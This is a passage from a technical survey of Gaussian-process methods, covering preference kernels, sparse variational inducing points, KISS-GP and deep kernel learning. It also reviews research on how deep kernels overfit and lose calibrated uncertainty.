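Rescaling f makes the denominator 1. The probability then depends only on the difference g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). It has the form of the probit classifier, with a pair of items as the input.

Any difference between jointly Gaussian values is Gaussian, so g is a Gaussian process too. Its kernel is the covariance between f(u) − f(v) and f(u′) − f(v′). Multiplying out the two differences gives four terms:

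k_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

This is the preference kernel. Swapping u and v changes the sign of g, so g(u, v) and g(v, u) are perfectly anti-correlated, and the probabilities that u beats v and that v beats u sum to 1.

Suppose three items lie at 0, 1 and 3, and k is the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1. The prior variance of g is 0.79 for the pair at 0 and 1, and 1.98 for the pair at 0 and 3. BALD scores a comparison of the first pair at 0.24 bits and of the second at 0.40, so it starts with the more dissimilar items. Comparing an item with itself scores zero. The kernel also links comparisons that share an item. The covariance between g(0, 1) and g(1, 3) is −0.27, because a win for the item at 0 is evidence that the item at 1 has a low value and is therefore less likely to beat the item at 3.

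*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, applied this to many people at once. It represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few shared functions, each with the preference kernel, so one person's comparisons help predict another's. The data came from a simulation and four real sources: sushi, films, votes for parties in the 2010 UK general election, and concentrations of heavy metals in the Swiss Jura. Each experiment had up to 1,000 users, who started with three or five labelled pairs each. Each strategy then chose ten more pairs per user. The table shows the error on held-out pairs, averaged over 25 random splits, for the version without personal information about the users.

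| Dataset | BALD | Maximum-entropy sampling | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15.3% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Sushi | 14.4% | 15.1% | 17.6% |
| Films | 16.3% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Election | 9.7% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Jura | 13.8% | 13.8% | 16.9% |

Querying uncertain pairs accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, and subtracting the noise adds less than one percentage point. Across the three models in the study, including one that treated each user separately, BALD was significantly better than maximum-entropy sampling in 9 of 15 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

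BALD's larger loss was on the election data, with the version of the model that used personal information. Its error was 20.2%, against 15.8% for maximum-entropy sampling. Personal information was misleading in the real datasets, since people with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences. A poor model may explain the loss, because BALD relies on the model to separate noise from uncertainty that more data could reduce. MacKay had warned of this weakness in information-based criteria in 1992.

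## Putting a neural network inside the kernel, 2005–2017

Pixel values can be a poor guide to which photographs are similar. Rotating a picture of a face by 20 degrees changes nearly every pixel, so a standard kernel on the pixel values gives little indication of which pictures show faces at similar angles. Neural networks handle such inputs well, but an ordinary network gives no predictive variance. Several groups therefore put a network inside the kernel, hoping to combine the network's accuracy with the Gaussian process's predictive variance.

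Computation was one obstacle. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. An exact Gaussian process trained on all of them needs a kernel matrix with 3.6 billion entries, and each Cholesky factorisation of that matrix takes about 36 trillion operations. Fitting the hyperparameters requires a new factorisation at every step of the search.

The other obstacle was the kernel. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that a smoothing kernel such as the squared-exponential makes poor use of a large dataset. With a short lengthscale, each prediction uses only the few measurements nearby. With a long one, the function varies so slowly that a small random subset of the data would give similar predictions. Either way, most of the extra data only helps estimate the lengthscale and the noise. MacKay had raised a similar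 worry in 1998, asking whether researchers who replaced neural networks with Gaussian processes had thrown the baby out with the bathwater.

### Inducing points and the variational bound

Inducing points reduce the computation. They are m extra inputs, far fewer than the n measurements, and the approximate model assumes that everything the data reveal about the function passes through its values there. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) rewrote a range of earlier approximations in these terms. Let Kₘₘ hold the kernel values between the inducing points, Kₙₘ those between the measured inputs and the inducing points, and Kₘₙ the same values with rows and columns swapped. The approximation replaces the full kernel matrix K with

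Q = Kₙₘ Kₘₘ⁻¹ Kₘₙ

This is the part of the prior covariance explained by the function's values at the inducing points. Using it reduces the number of operations from order n³ to order nm².

We still have to choose where the inducing points go. Earlier methods treated their positions as additional hyperparameters and maximised the marginal likelihood of the approximate model. In *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, Titsias warns that this fits a different model from the intended one, with many more parameters to adjust, and that nothing keeps it close to the exact Gaussian process.

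Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, solved this with a lower bound on the exact marginal likelihood. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p), the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For any distribution q over functions,

log p(y) = average over q of log p(y | f) − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

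The last term cannot be negative, so the other two together never exceed log p(y). They also don't involve the exact posterior, so a computer can maximise them. With the hyperparameters fixed, log p(y) is a constant, and raising the bound by moving the inducing points must bring q closer to the exact posterior. For Gaussian noise, the best q gives

log p(y) ≥ log N(y | 0, Q + σₙ²I) − trace(K − Q) / 2σₙ²

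where N(y | 0, Q + σₙ²I) is the density of the measurements under a Gaussian with mean zero and that covariance. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total prior variance at the measured inputs that the inducing points leave unexplained.

In the two-reading example, with readings of 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, the exact log marginal likelihood is −2.34. With a single inducing point at x = 0.5, the density term alone is −1.54, which makes the approximate model look better than the exact one. Subtracting the trace penalty of 2.21 lowers the total to −3.75. With inducing points at both measured inputs, Q equals K, so the penalty is zero and the bound equals the exact value of −2.34.

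A poor set of inducing points also distorts the error bars. With the single point at 0.5, the predictive variance there is 0.060 instead of 0.087, because the approximation treats both readings as direct evidence about that one value. At x = 3 the variance is 0.998 instead of 0.978. Refitting the noise variance raises it by the average unexplained variance, because of the trace term, so the model counts structure it cannot represent as noise.

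Titsias tested the bound on 200 points with one input. With 15 inducing points it reached −55.5708, compared with an exact maximum of −55.5647, and the fitted hyperparameters matched. On 20 of the same points, the new method reproduced the exact result, while an earlier method without the penalty gave erratic error bars and a mean curve that passed through every measurement. *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* (Matthews, Hensman and colleagues, 2016) later showed that maximising the bound minimises a divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors as whole processes, not just at the measured inputs.

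Every step of this method still uses the entire dataset. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, removed that requirement by storing an explicit Gaussian distribution q(u) for the function's values u at the inducing points. The bound then becomes a sum with one term per measurement, minus a single divergence:

Σᵢ average over q of log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)) − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

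The sum over a random batch of measurements, scaled up to the size of the dataset, is an unbiased estimate of the sum over the whole dataset, so the optimizer can take a step after each batch. The same form works for class labels because each term depends on the function's value at only one input.

Hensman and colleagues modelled the prices of 75,000 apartments in England and Wales by latitude and longitude, using 800 inducing points and batches of 1,000. The mean squared error on 10,000 test prices was 0.426 on a normalised logarithmic scale, compared with an average of 0.502 for exact Gaussian processes fitted to random subsets of 1,200 prices. In *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026), Waxman, Llorente and Djurić still described variational inducing points as the most widely used way to choose and place such points.

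### Inducing points on a grid

The deep kernels of 2015 used a different approximation, KISS-GP, which Wilson and Nickisch introduced in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)* (2015). They objected that methods whose computation grows with nm², where n is the number of training points and m the number of inducing points, need a small m. A small m often harms predictions badly and prevents the model from learning a detailed kernel. KISS-GP puts the inducing points on a regular grid and estimates the other kernel values by interpolation.

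For example, take a grid with spacing 0.5 and the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1. An input at x = 0.2 lies between the grid points 0 and 0.5, so its covariance with the grid point at 1 is approximately

0.6 × k(0, 1) + 0.4 × k(0.5, 1) = 0.717

The exact value is 0.726. A finer grid, or cubic interpolation from four neighbours, brings the two closer. Collecting the interpolation weights for all the measurements in a matrix W gives

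K ≈ W Kₘₘ Wᵀ

With cubic interpolation on one input, each row of W has only four non-zero entries, so multiplying a vector by W takes about 4n operations. On an evenly spaced grid, Kₘₘ is constant along each diagonal, and a fast Fourier transform can multiply it by a vector in about m log m operations. KISS-GP solves the equations by conjugate gradients, which needs only a modest number of these multiplications, instead of factorising an n-by-n matrix. *Thoughts on Massively Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2015) puts the computation at the order of n, compared with m²n for standard inducing-point methods. The grid can have more points than the dataset.

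KISS-GP becomes impractical with many inputs because its grid grows too large. A grid with 20 points per side has 400 points for two inputs and 3.2 million for five. Wilson and colleagues say in their 2016 paper that the method does not typically apply to more than five inputs. A photograph has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so they must first be condensed to a few numbers, which a neural network can do.

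### Infinite networks and stacked Gaussian processes

Researchers had already combined neural networks and Gaussian processes in other ways. In the 1990s Neal showed that a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. The output is a sum of many small independent random contributions, so the central limit theorem makes its values at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian. But in this limit the kernel is fixed before any data arrive, and the hidden units no longer adapt to the task. Deep Gaussian processes, which Damianou and Lawrence proposed in 2013, feed the output of one Gaussian process into another. They can learn a representation, but the combined model is not a Gaussian process, so the exact variance formula no longer applies. Wilson, Hu and colleagues point out in *Deep Kernel Learning*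 (2015) that deep Gaussian processes need elaborate approximations and typically do not scale beyond a few thousand training points.

### How a deep kernel works

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Let g(x) be the output of a network with weights w. A deep kernel applies a standard kernel k to these outputs:

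k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

The network g is the feature extractor, and its outputs are features. The deep kernel is always valid because a standard kernel is valid for any list of inputs, including g(x₁), …, g(xₙ). For fixed weights, the model is therefore an ordinary Gaussian process over the original inputs, and the usual results on conditioning still hold, including the formula for the predictive variance.

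The weights become hyperparameters. Training maximises the log marginal likelihood L over the weights, the kernel's own settings and the noise variance together, using the chain rule:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂A × ∂A/∂g × ∂g/∂w

where A = K + σₙ²I as before, with K computed from the deep kernel. The first factor measures how the marginal likelihood responds to each covariance, and it has a formula:

∂L/∂A = ½ (A⁻¹yyᵀA⁻¹ − A⁻¹)

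The second factor measures how each covariance changes with the features. The third comes from backpropagation, the standard method for computing how a network's output changes with each weight.

In the two-reading example, suppose a change in the weights raises the covariance between the two inputs by a small amount δ. The log marginal likelihood rises by 1.06δ if the readings are 1 and 1, and falls by 3.39δ if they are 1 and −1. A squared-exponential kernel gives two inputs a higher covariance when their features are closer, so training moves the inputs closer together in feature space if their readings agree and farther apart if they differ.

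Wilson and colleagues trained their 2015 model in stages:

1. Train an ordinary neural network to predict the targets with a squared-error penalty.
2. Take the features from its top layer and fit a Gaussian process with KISS-GP to them.
3. Compute the features of the training inputs, build the approximate kernel matrix, and evaluate the marginal likelihood and its derivatives.
4. Move all the weights and kernel settings a small step in the direction that raises the marginal likelihood, then repeat from stage 3.

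Predicting at a new input takes a single pass through the network to compute g(x∗), followed by computing its kernel values with the training features or inducing points and applying the usual formulas for the mean and variance. Other Bayesian treatments of neural networks often have to sample many settings of the weights and average their predictions.

With a neural network inside the kernel, an input's distance from the data is measured between the network's features. A picture of a stranger can get a narrow error bar if the network maps it close to pictures of other people at the same angle, as the designers intended. But the network can also map an input close to the training data when the model has no basis for predicting it, and the error bar can then be narrow too. Later researchers called this failure feature collapse.

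### Pretraining on unlabelled images, 2007

In 2007 Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, built a deep kernel for tasks with many images but few labels. They first trained a deep belief net, one layer at a time, to represent the images without using labels. They then computed the Gaussian process's covariances with a squared-exponential kernel on the net's top-layer features, and used the labels to adjust the net's weights by backpropagating through the kernel matrix.

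The main test was to estimate the angle of a face. Salakhutdinov and Hinton made 13,000 small patches from 400 photographs of 40 people, rotating each patch by up to 90 degrees either way. The training set had 12,000 patches from 30 people, with at most 1,000 of the patches labelled, and the test set had 1,000 patches from the other 10 people. The table shows the root mean squared error in degrees. Principal components are the weighted sums of pixels that vary most. Their column shows a best case, because the number of components was chosen to minimize error on the test data.

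| Labelled patches | Kernel on pixels | Kernel on principal components | Kernel on pretrained features | After adjusting the weights to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

The adjusted kernel with 100 labels beat the pixel kernel with 1,000. With 1,000 labels, its error on faces partly covered by random rectangles was 9.1 degrees, still well below the pixel kernel's 16.3 on uncovered faces.

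Salakhutdinov and Hinton acknowledged that the network's 2.8 million parameters might look excessive for 12,000 images, but argued that each image supplied hundreds of pixel values to model, not just one label, and that the labels only slightly adjusted features the network had already learned. Their experiments evaluated the predictions but not the variances. They also used exact Gaussian processes, which limited how much labelled data they could use.

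### Training the network and the Gaussian process together, 2014

In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2014), Calandra, Peters and colleagues trained a small network and a Gaussian process together on the marginal likelihood alone, without the unlabelled data used in earlier work. They argued that features learned without labels may not suit the task. They wanted to model functions with jumps, which a smooth kernel models badly, such as the joint angles of a walking robot whose feet hit the ground.

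Their simplest test was a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0, measured with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The 100 training inputs came from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the 500 test inputs were spread evenly from −5 to 5. The network had one input, six hidden units and two outputs. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel had a test error of 0.58, worse than always predicting 0.5. The deep kernel's test error was 0.02. The network had put the jump into the features, so the Gaussian process only had to fit a smooth function of them.

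Calandra and colleagues noted with approval that the uncertainty stayed small over the whole range. But a sample of 100 from that Gaussian rarely has any inputs beyond 3 in either direction, where an ordinary Gaussian process would have returned to its prior width. The deep kernel's narrow error bars were right only because the step function happens to be flat outside the data.

On the robot, with 400 training points and 500 test points, the deep kernel reduced the error in the knee angle only slightly, from 0.20 with the ordinary kernel to 0.19. A version with a purely linear network did much worse, with an error of 0.03 on the training points and 0.66 on the test points. According to a later revision of the paper, the model tends to overfit when the network has more parameters than there are data points. Averaging over possible networks would be the ideal remedy, but it cannot be computed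 exactly. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) builds on the model to choose training data.

### Deep kernel learning, 2015

Exact computation had limited these models to a few thousand labelled points. Wilson and colleagues combined a deep kernel with KISS-GP and tested it on 16 UCI regression datasets with between 2,565 and about 2 million examples. The network output only two features, which kept KISS-GP's grid small. They applied either a squared-exponential kernel or a spectral mixture kernel to these features. The spectral mixture kernel is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps multiplied by cosines, and it can also represent repeating patterns.

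Wilson and colleagues compared the deep kernels with a stand-alone network of the same design and with Gaussian processes on the raw inputs. The datasets were too large for exact Gaussian processes, so they used random-feature approximations. They checked these against exact Gaussian processes on the smaller datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test data, averaged over five splits of 90% for training and 10% for testing. The "best kernel" column gives the result for the best of several flexible kernels from an earlier study.

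| Dataset | Examples | Gaussian process, squared-exponential | Gaussian process, best kernel | Network alone | Deep kernel, squared-exponential | Deep kernel, spectral mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 2,565 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pumadyn | 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Kin40k | 40,000 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
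| CTslice | 53,500 | 7.13 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Electric | 2,049,280 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

The spectral mixture version had a lower error than the network alone on 15 datasets and tied with it on the other. The median reduction was about 9%, so the large improvement on Kin40k is not typical. The deep kernels easily outperformed the squared-exponential kernel on raw inputs, but that was a weak baseline. The best flexible kernel beat them on Parkinsons and Pumadyn and came close on several other datasets.

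With the squared-exponential kernel, the Gaussian process layer usually added about 10% or less to the time for one training step. With the spectral mixture kernel, a step sometimes took much longer, and on one dataset it took more than three times as long as with the network alone.

Wilson and colleagues also repeated the face-angle test. With all 12,000 labels, the deep kernel's error was 6.07 degrees, compared with the 6.42 that Salakhutdinov and Hinton had obtained with 1,000 labels and pretraining. The two features captured the face's angle but not the person's identity. The deep kernel gave high covariances to test faces at similar angles, while the covariances from a kernel on the raw pixels were spread widely across angles.

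These tests measured the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the error bars. The only evidence about uncertainty was a plot of a function with several jumps, in which the deep kernel's 95% band looked reasonable. Wilson and colleagues said they used squared error because predictive distributions were not readily available for the other methods, or because earlier work on those problems had used it.

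They also had a theoretical reason for confidence. They wrote that the model can draw on more information as the data grow, but "its complexity is automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process", so it would need neither regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small) nor cross-validation (tuning on held-out data). "Calibrated" here refers to the model's flexibility, not the coverage of its intervals.

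Proponents of deep kernels argued that maximising the marginal likelihood would limit overfitting, as it had for kernels with a handful of hyperparameters. On the Gas dataset, the network had about 650,000 weights for some 2,300 training examples. Researchers later found that maximising the marginal likelihood over so many weights can overfit.

### Classification and millions of examples, 2016

The 2015 model handled only regression with a single output, and each training step used the whole dataset. In 2016 Wilson and colleagues adapted it to classification by combining the grid with Hensman and colleagues' method of training on small batches. A network produces several features, a separate Gaussian process acts on each feature or small group of features, and a matrix of learned weights mixes the results into one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities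 by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because each Gaussian process has only a few inputs, its grid stays small even when the network has many features.

Training maximises the variational bound, using random draws from q(u) to estimate the average log probability of the labels. Each draw takes little computation because interpolation gives the function's values at the data as weighted sums of its values at the grid points. One draw per step was enough. As in 2015, the network was first trained in the ordinary way.

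The comparison included a Gaussian process fitted to the features of a trained network whose weights stayed fixed. The table gives each method's accuracy and its negative log probability per test example, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, fixed features | Accuracy, joint training | Negative log probability, network alone | Negative log probability, joint training |
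|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | 5.9 million | 77.3% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 0.474 | 0.461 |
| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 82.4% | 82.7% | 86.0% | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| Connect-4 positions | 67,557 | 80.5% | 81.1% | 84.1% | 0.495 | 0.449 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.738 | 0.734 |

Most of the improvement came from joint training. A Gaussian process on fixed features barely beat the network alone, and adding another ordinary layer to the network did not consistently help. On the airline data, an inducing-point Gaussian process without a network reached about 67.5% accuracy after about 11 hours of training, while the deep kernel took about 4 hours.

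The negative log probability does reward good uncertainty estimates, and it improved clearly on the cover-type and Connect-4 data. It hardly changed on images, where the difference was 0.004 on CIFAR-10, 0.001 on photographs of house numbers and zero on MNIST. All of these test sets resemble their training data, so even a better score would not show that the model recognises unfamiliar inputs.

### Testing unfamiliar images, 2017

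Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*, tested the uncertainty more directly. They expected a deep kernel to do better than an ordinary classifier on inputs far from the training data, because softmax on top of a linear layer grows more confident the further an input lies from the boundary between classes, while a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior. This helps only if unfamiliar images have features far from those of the training images.

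Their model applied one squared-exponential kernel to the whole top layer, using the inducing points of Titsias and the batch training of Hensman and colleagues instead of a grid. On MNIST it generally had lower error and higher log likelihood than the plain network, most clearly when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with a 40-layer network, they could not train the model from random weights, so they trained an ordinary classifier for 225 or 300 passes through the data before switching to the Gaussian process. The final model was only marginally better than the network alone, and with 10% of the data the longest-trained plain network had the lowest error.

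The main experiments used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. One attack shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. As the shift grew, the deep kernel's error on MNIST rose much more slowly than the plain network's. A stronger attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Against the deep kernel, it failed on 381 of 1,000 test images, and where it succeeded, it needed larger changes on average than it did against the plain network.

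An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack's search works poorly on that kind of model. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore also tested images altered to fool the plain network. The deep kernel still did better than that network, but by a smaller margin, and it roughly matched a deeper ordinary network in error and log likelihood. For large alterations, its predictions approached equal probabilities for all ten digits, which they called an excellent sign that the model was not overconfident in unknown regions. They concluded that such hybrids were promising for detecting when a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

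## How deep kernels overfit and lost their uncertainty, 2019–2021

After testing deep kernels on altered digits, Bradshaw and colleagues were hopeful that the models could detect when they lacked the information to make a reliable prediction. In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Tran, Bonilla and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether such models are right as often as their stated probabilities imply.

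Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which groups test predictions into bins by the probability the model gives to its chosen class. In each bin, it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of correct predictions, then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, a model might make 600 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 400 at 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

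Tran and colleagues tested three ways of combining convolutions with Gaussian processes on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and none was calibrated. Bradshaw and colleagues' model was underconfident. Wilson and colleagues' 2016 classifier was overconfident, and so was a Gaussian process with convolutions in its kernel but no neural network.

Tran and colleagues also trained models on MNIST digits and then gave them images of the letters A to J. Bradshaw and colleagues' model was rightly very uncertain about the letters when its network was shallow, but it labelled many of them confidently when the network was deeper. Calibration improved when Tran and colleagues averaged over many random versions of the network's weights, which suggests that relying on a single fitted set was part of the problem.

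### A jagged fit to 200 points

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, traced the problem to the marginal likelihood. In their simplest example, they fitted three models to 200 noisy measurements of a function with one input: an ordinary Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a deep kernel whose network has about 5,350 weights, and a plain network of the same depth. They trained the plain network to minimise squared error, for the same number of steps as the deep kernel.

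The ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel's curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly beyond the data. The plain network overfitted slightly, but less than the deep kernel, so adding a Gaussian process had made the network worse. Training was also unstable, with repeated spikes in the marginal likelihood. Five runs from different starting weights often ended with different likelihoods and different curves. Lowering the learning rate helped only slightly, and training on fewer measurements made the overfitting much worse.

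The deep kernel's correlation between function values stayed close to 1 across the whole input range, which means the network had placed all the inputs close together in feature space relative to the lengthscale. A curve can still be jagged under such a kernel if the signal variance is large. With a signal variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.99, the difference between two function values has variance 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, so the values typically differ by about 1.4.

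### The data-fit term at the optimum

Ober and colleagues explained this preference for high correlation with a short proof. Write the covariance matrix of the n measurements as A = s²(C + rI), where s² is the signal variance, C is the matrix of correlations between function values, and r is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. Let Q = yᵀ(C + rI)⁻¹y. The log marginal likelihood is then

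−Q/(2s²) − (n/2) log s² − ½ log |C + rI| − (n/2) log 2π

The derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to s² is Q/(2s⁴) − n/(2s²), which is zero when s² = Q/n. Substituting this value into the data-fit term, −Q/(2s²), gives −n/2 for every kernel.

For 200 measurements this is −100, roughly where the data-fit term settled in all five runs. Two kernels with adjustable signal variances can therefore differ in maximised marginal likelihood only through the complexity term. Ober and colleagues concluded that a flexible kernel raises the marginal likelihood mainly by correlating the inputs as strongly as possible, because that shrinks the determinant |C + rI|.

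The effect appears with just two readings. With a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and correlation ρ, the determinant of A is 1.21 − ρ². Raising the correlation from 0.61 to 1 lowers half the log determinant from −0.09 to −0.78, which contributes 0.69 to the log marginal likelihood. A network can raise the correlation to 1 by giving both inputs the same features. Whether the log marginal likelihood rises overall depends on the values of the readings. The last column of the table shows the result of refitting the signal variance while keeping the noise variance at a tenth of it.

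| Readings | Correlation | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | After refitting the signal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.61 | −0.586 | +0.086 | −2.338 | −2.218 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | −0.476 | +0.780 | −1.534 | −1.316 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.61 | −2.026 | +0.086 | −3.778 | −3.458 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | −10.000 | +0.780 | −11.058 | −4.360 |

Giving the inputs the same features raises the log marginal likelihood by 0.80 if the readings agree and lowers it by 7.28 if they conflict. Noise is then the only explanation for the difference of 2 between the conflicting readings, which is far too large for a noise standard deviation of 0.32.

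After the refit, the data-fit term is −1 in all four rows, as the proof shows. The change still gains 0.90 when the readings agree and loses 0.90 when they conflict. The penalty now comes from the signal variance, which rises from 2.0 to 10 when the readings conflict.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, make this point in general. Substituting s² = Q/n into the complexity penalty gives

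(n/2) log(Q/n) + ½ log |C + rI|

and Q measures how badly the kernel fits the data. They add that Ober and colleagues' argument would apply to ordinary kernels too. A squared-exponential kernel could shrink its determinant just by increasing its lengthscale, but in practice fitted lengthscales are not especially long.

As Wilson and colleagues argue, the pressure to fit the data remains. But an ordinary kernel applies the same lengthscale to every pair of inputs, so it cannot bring inputs with similar readings together without also bringing in the conflicting inputs between them, whereas a network can. For example, if the readings at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1, 1 and −1, a network could map 0 and 2 to one feature value, and 1 and 3 to another far away. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the deep kernel's log marginal likelihood is −3.07, compared with −5.68 for a model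 that treats all four readings as noise with variance 1, so the data are about 14 times as probable under the deep kernel. If the readings really were noise, the deep kernel's 95% interval for the next reading at any of these inputs would contain that reading only 38% of the time.

Wilson and colleagues accept that maximising the marginal likelihood can lead to poor predictions. Lotfi, Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues had already shown in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that it can cause both overfitting and underfitting. They proposed a conditional version, which scores how well the model predicts some of the training data given the rest. Ober objects in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) that they compared the two objectives on deep kernels using only 100 training steps, far too few to show the eventual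 result of training with either.

### Regression benchmarks

Ober and colleagues then tested the models on five UCI regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They measured test log likelihood, the negative of the average log score on held-out targets, so higher is better. They rescaled the targets to have variance 1, so always predicting the training mean and variance scores about −1.42.

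They trained each deep kernel in two ways, using either the whole dataset or a small random batch at every step. The table also gives each kernel's log marginal likelihood, or its variational lower bound, per training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary Gaussian process, test | Network alone, whole dataset, test | Deep kernel, whole dataset, marginal likelihood | Deep kernel, whole dataset, test | Deep kernel, small batches, marginal likelihood | Deep kernel, small batches, test |
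|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | 2.47 | −67.55 | 0.47 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | 3.01 | −2.63 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 2.62 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −0.32 | −1.86 | −0.35 | −1.29 |

When trained on the whole dataset at every step, the deep kernel had a lower test log likelihood than the ordinary Gaussian process on four of the five datasets, despite a much higher marginal likelihood. On Boston, it fitted the training data almost exactly. Its squared-error score on the test data was only slightly worse than the ordinary Gaussian process's, so its very low test log likelihood of −67.55 came mostly from error bars that were far too narrow. The deep kernel also did worse than the plain network on Energy, Power and Protein, but better on Boston and Kin40K.

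Small batches improved the deep kernel's test log likelihood on every dataset and lowered its marginal likelihood on all but Kin40K. The usual explanation for the improvement is that batch noise, the random variation between batches, keeps the network from settling into a solution that depends on chance features of the training data.

On Boston and Energy, switching to small batches also meant replacing the exact Gaussian process with an inducing-point approximation, so batch size may not explain all of the improvement there. On the other three datasets, both versions used 1,000 inducing points. Ober and colleagues limited full-batch training to 8,000 steps, which may be why it reached a lower marginal likelihood on Kin40K.

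### Ages of faces and larger batches

The next experiment used UTKFace, a set of 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with age. The models predicted age, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Ober and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then either trained it further on its own, fitted a Gaussian process to the network's ten features with the weights fixed, or trained the network and the Gaussian process jointly. The table compares batches of 100 and 200 images, and the marginal likelihood column gives the variational bound as a log value per image.

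| Model | Batch size | Marginal likelihood | Test error | Test log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100 | none | 0.41 | −53.7 |
| Network alone | 200 | none | 0.39 | −48.5 |
| Fixed features | 100 | 1.05 | 0.31 | −7.6 |
| Fixed features | 200 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −5.4 |
| Joint training | 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | −4.7 |
| Joint training | 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | −10.4 |

Doubling the batch size raised the jointly trained model's marginal likelihood and lowered its test error, but its error bars got worse and its test log likelihood fell from −4.7 to −10.4. Even −4.7 is well below the −1.42 of a forecaster who ignores the photographs. The jointly trained model's error was 0.04 on the training faces and at least 0.34 on new ones, so its error bars were much too narrow for those.

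These figures average only three runs, and the difference between −4.7 and −10.4 is less than twice its standard error. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is firmer. When the batch size rose from 100 to 500, the jointly trained model's test log likelihood fell from −1.13 to −1.45, with standard errors of 0.01 or less, while its accuracy stayed at 79%. With fixed features, the log likelihood rose slightly, from −1.14 to −1.07. Adding randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images raised the scores but did not remove the effect.

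Ober and colleagues suggest that batch noise protects deep kernels more than it protects plain networks. The UTKFace results above support this, but the CIFAR-10 results do not. On CIFAR-10, the plain network's test log likelihood fell further than the deep kernel's, from −2.30 to −2.88, and the plain network scored worse at both batch sizes.

A test on 5,000 MNIST digits used the whole dataset at every step, so there was no batch noise. All the models started from the same trained network. Further ordinary training brought the network's loss almost to zero without harming its test accuracy, while the jointly trained deep kernel overfitted significantly. A Gaussian process on fixed features had the highest training loss and, by a small margin, the best test accuracy. The ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, so it can improve little once the network separates the digits. The deep kernel's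 objective also includes a log determinant, which training can keep lowering by moving the images closer together in feature space.

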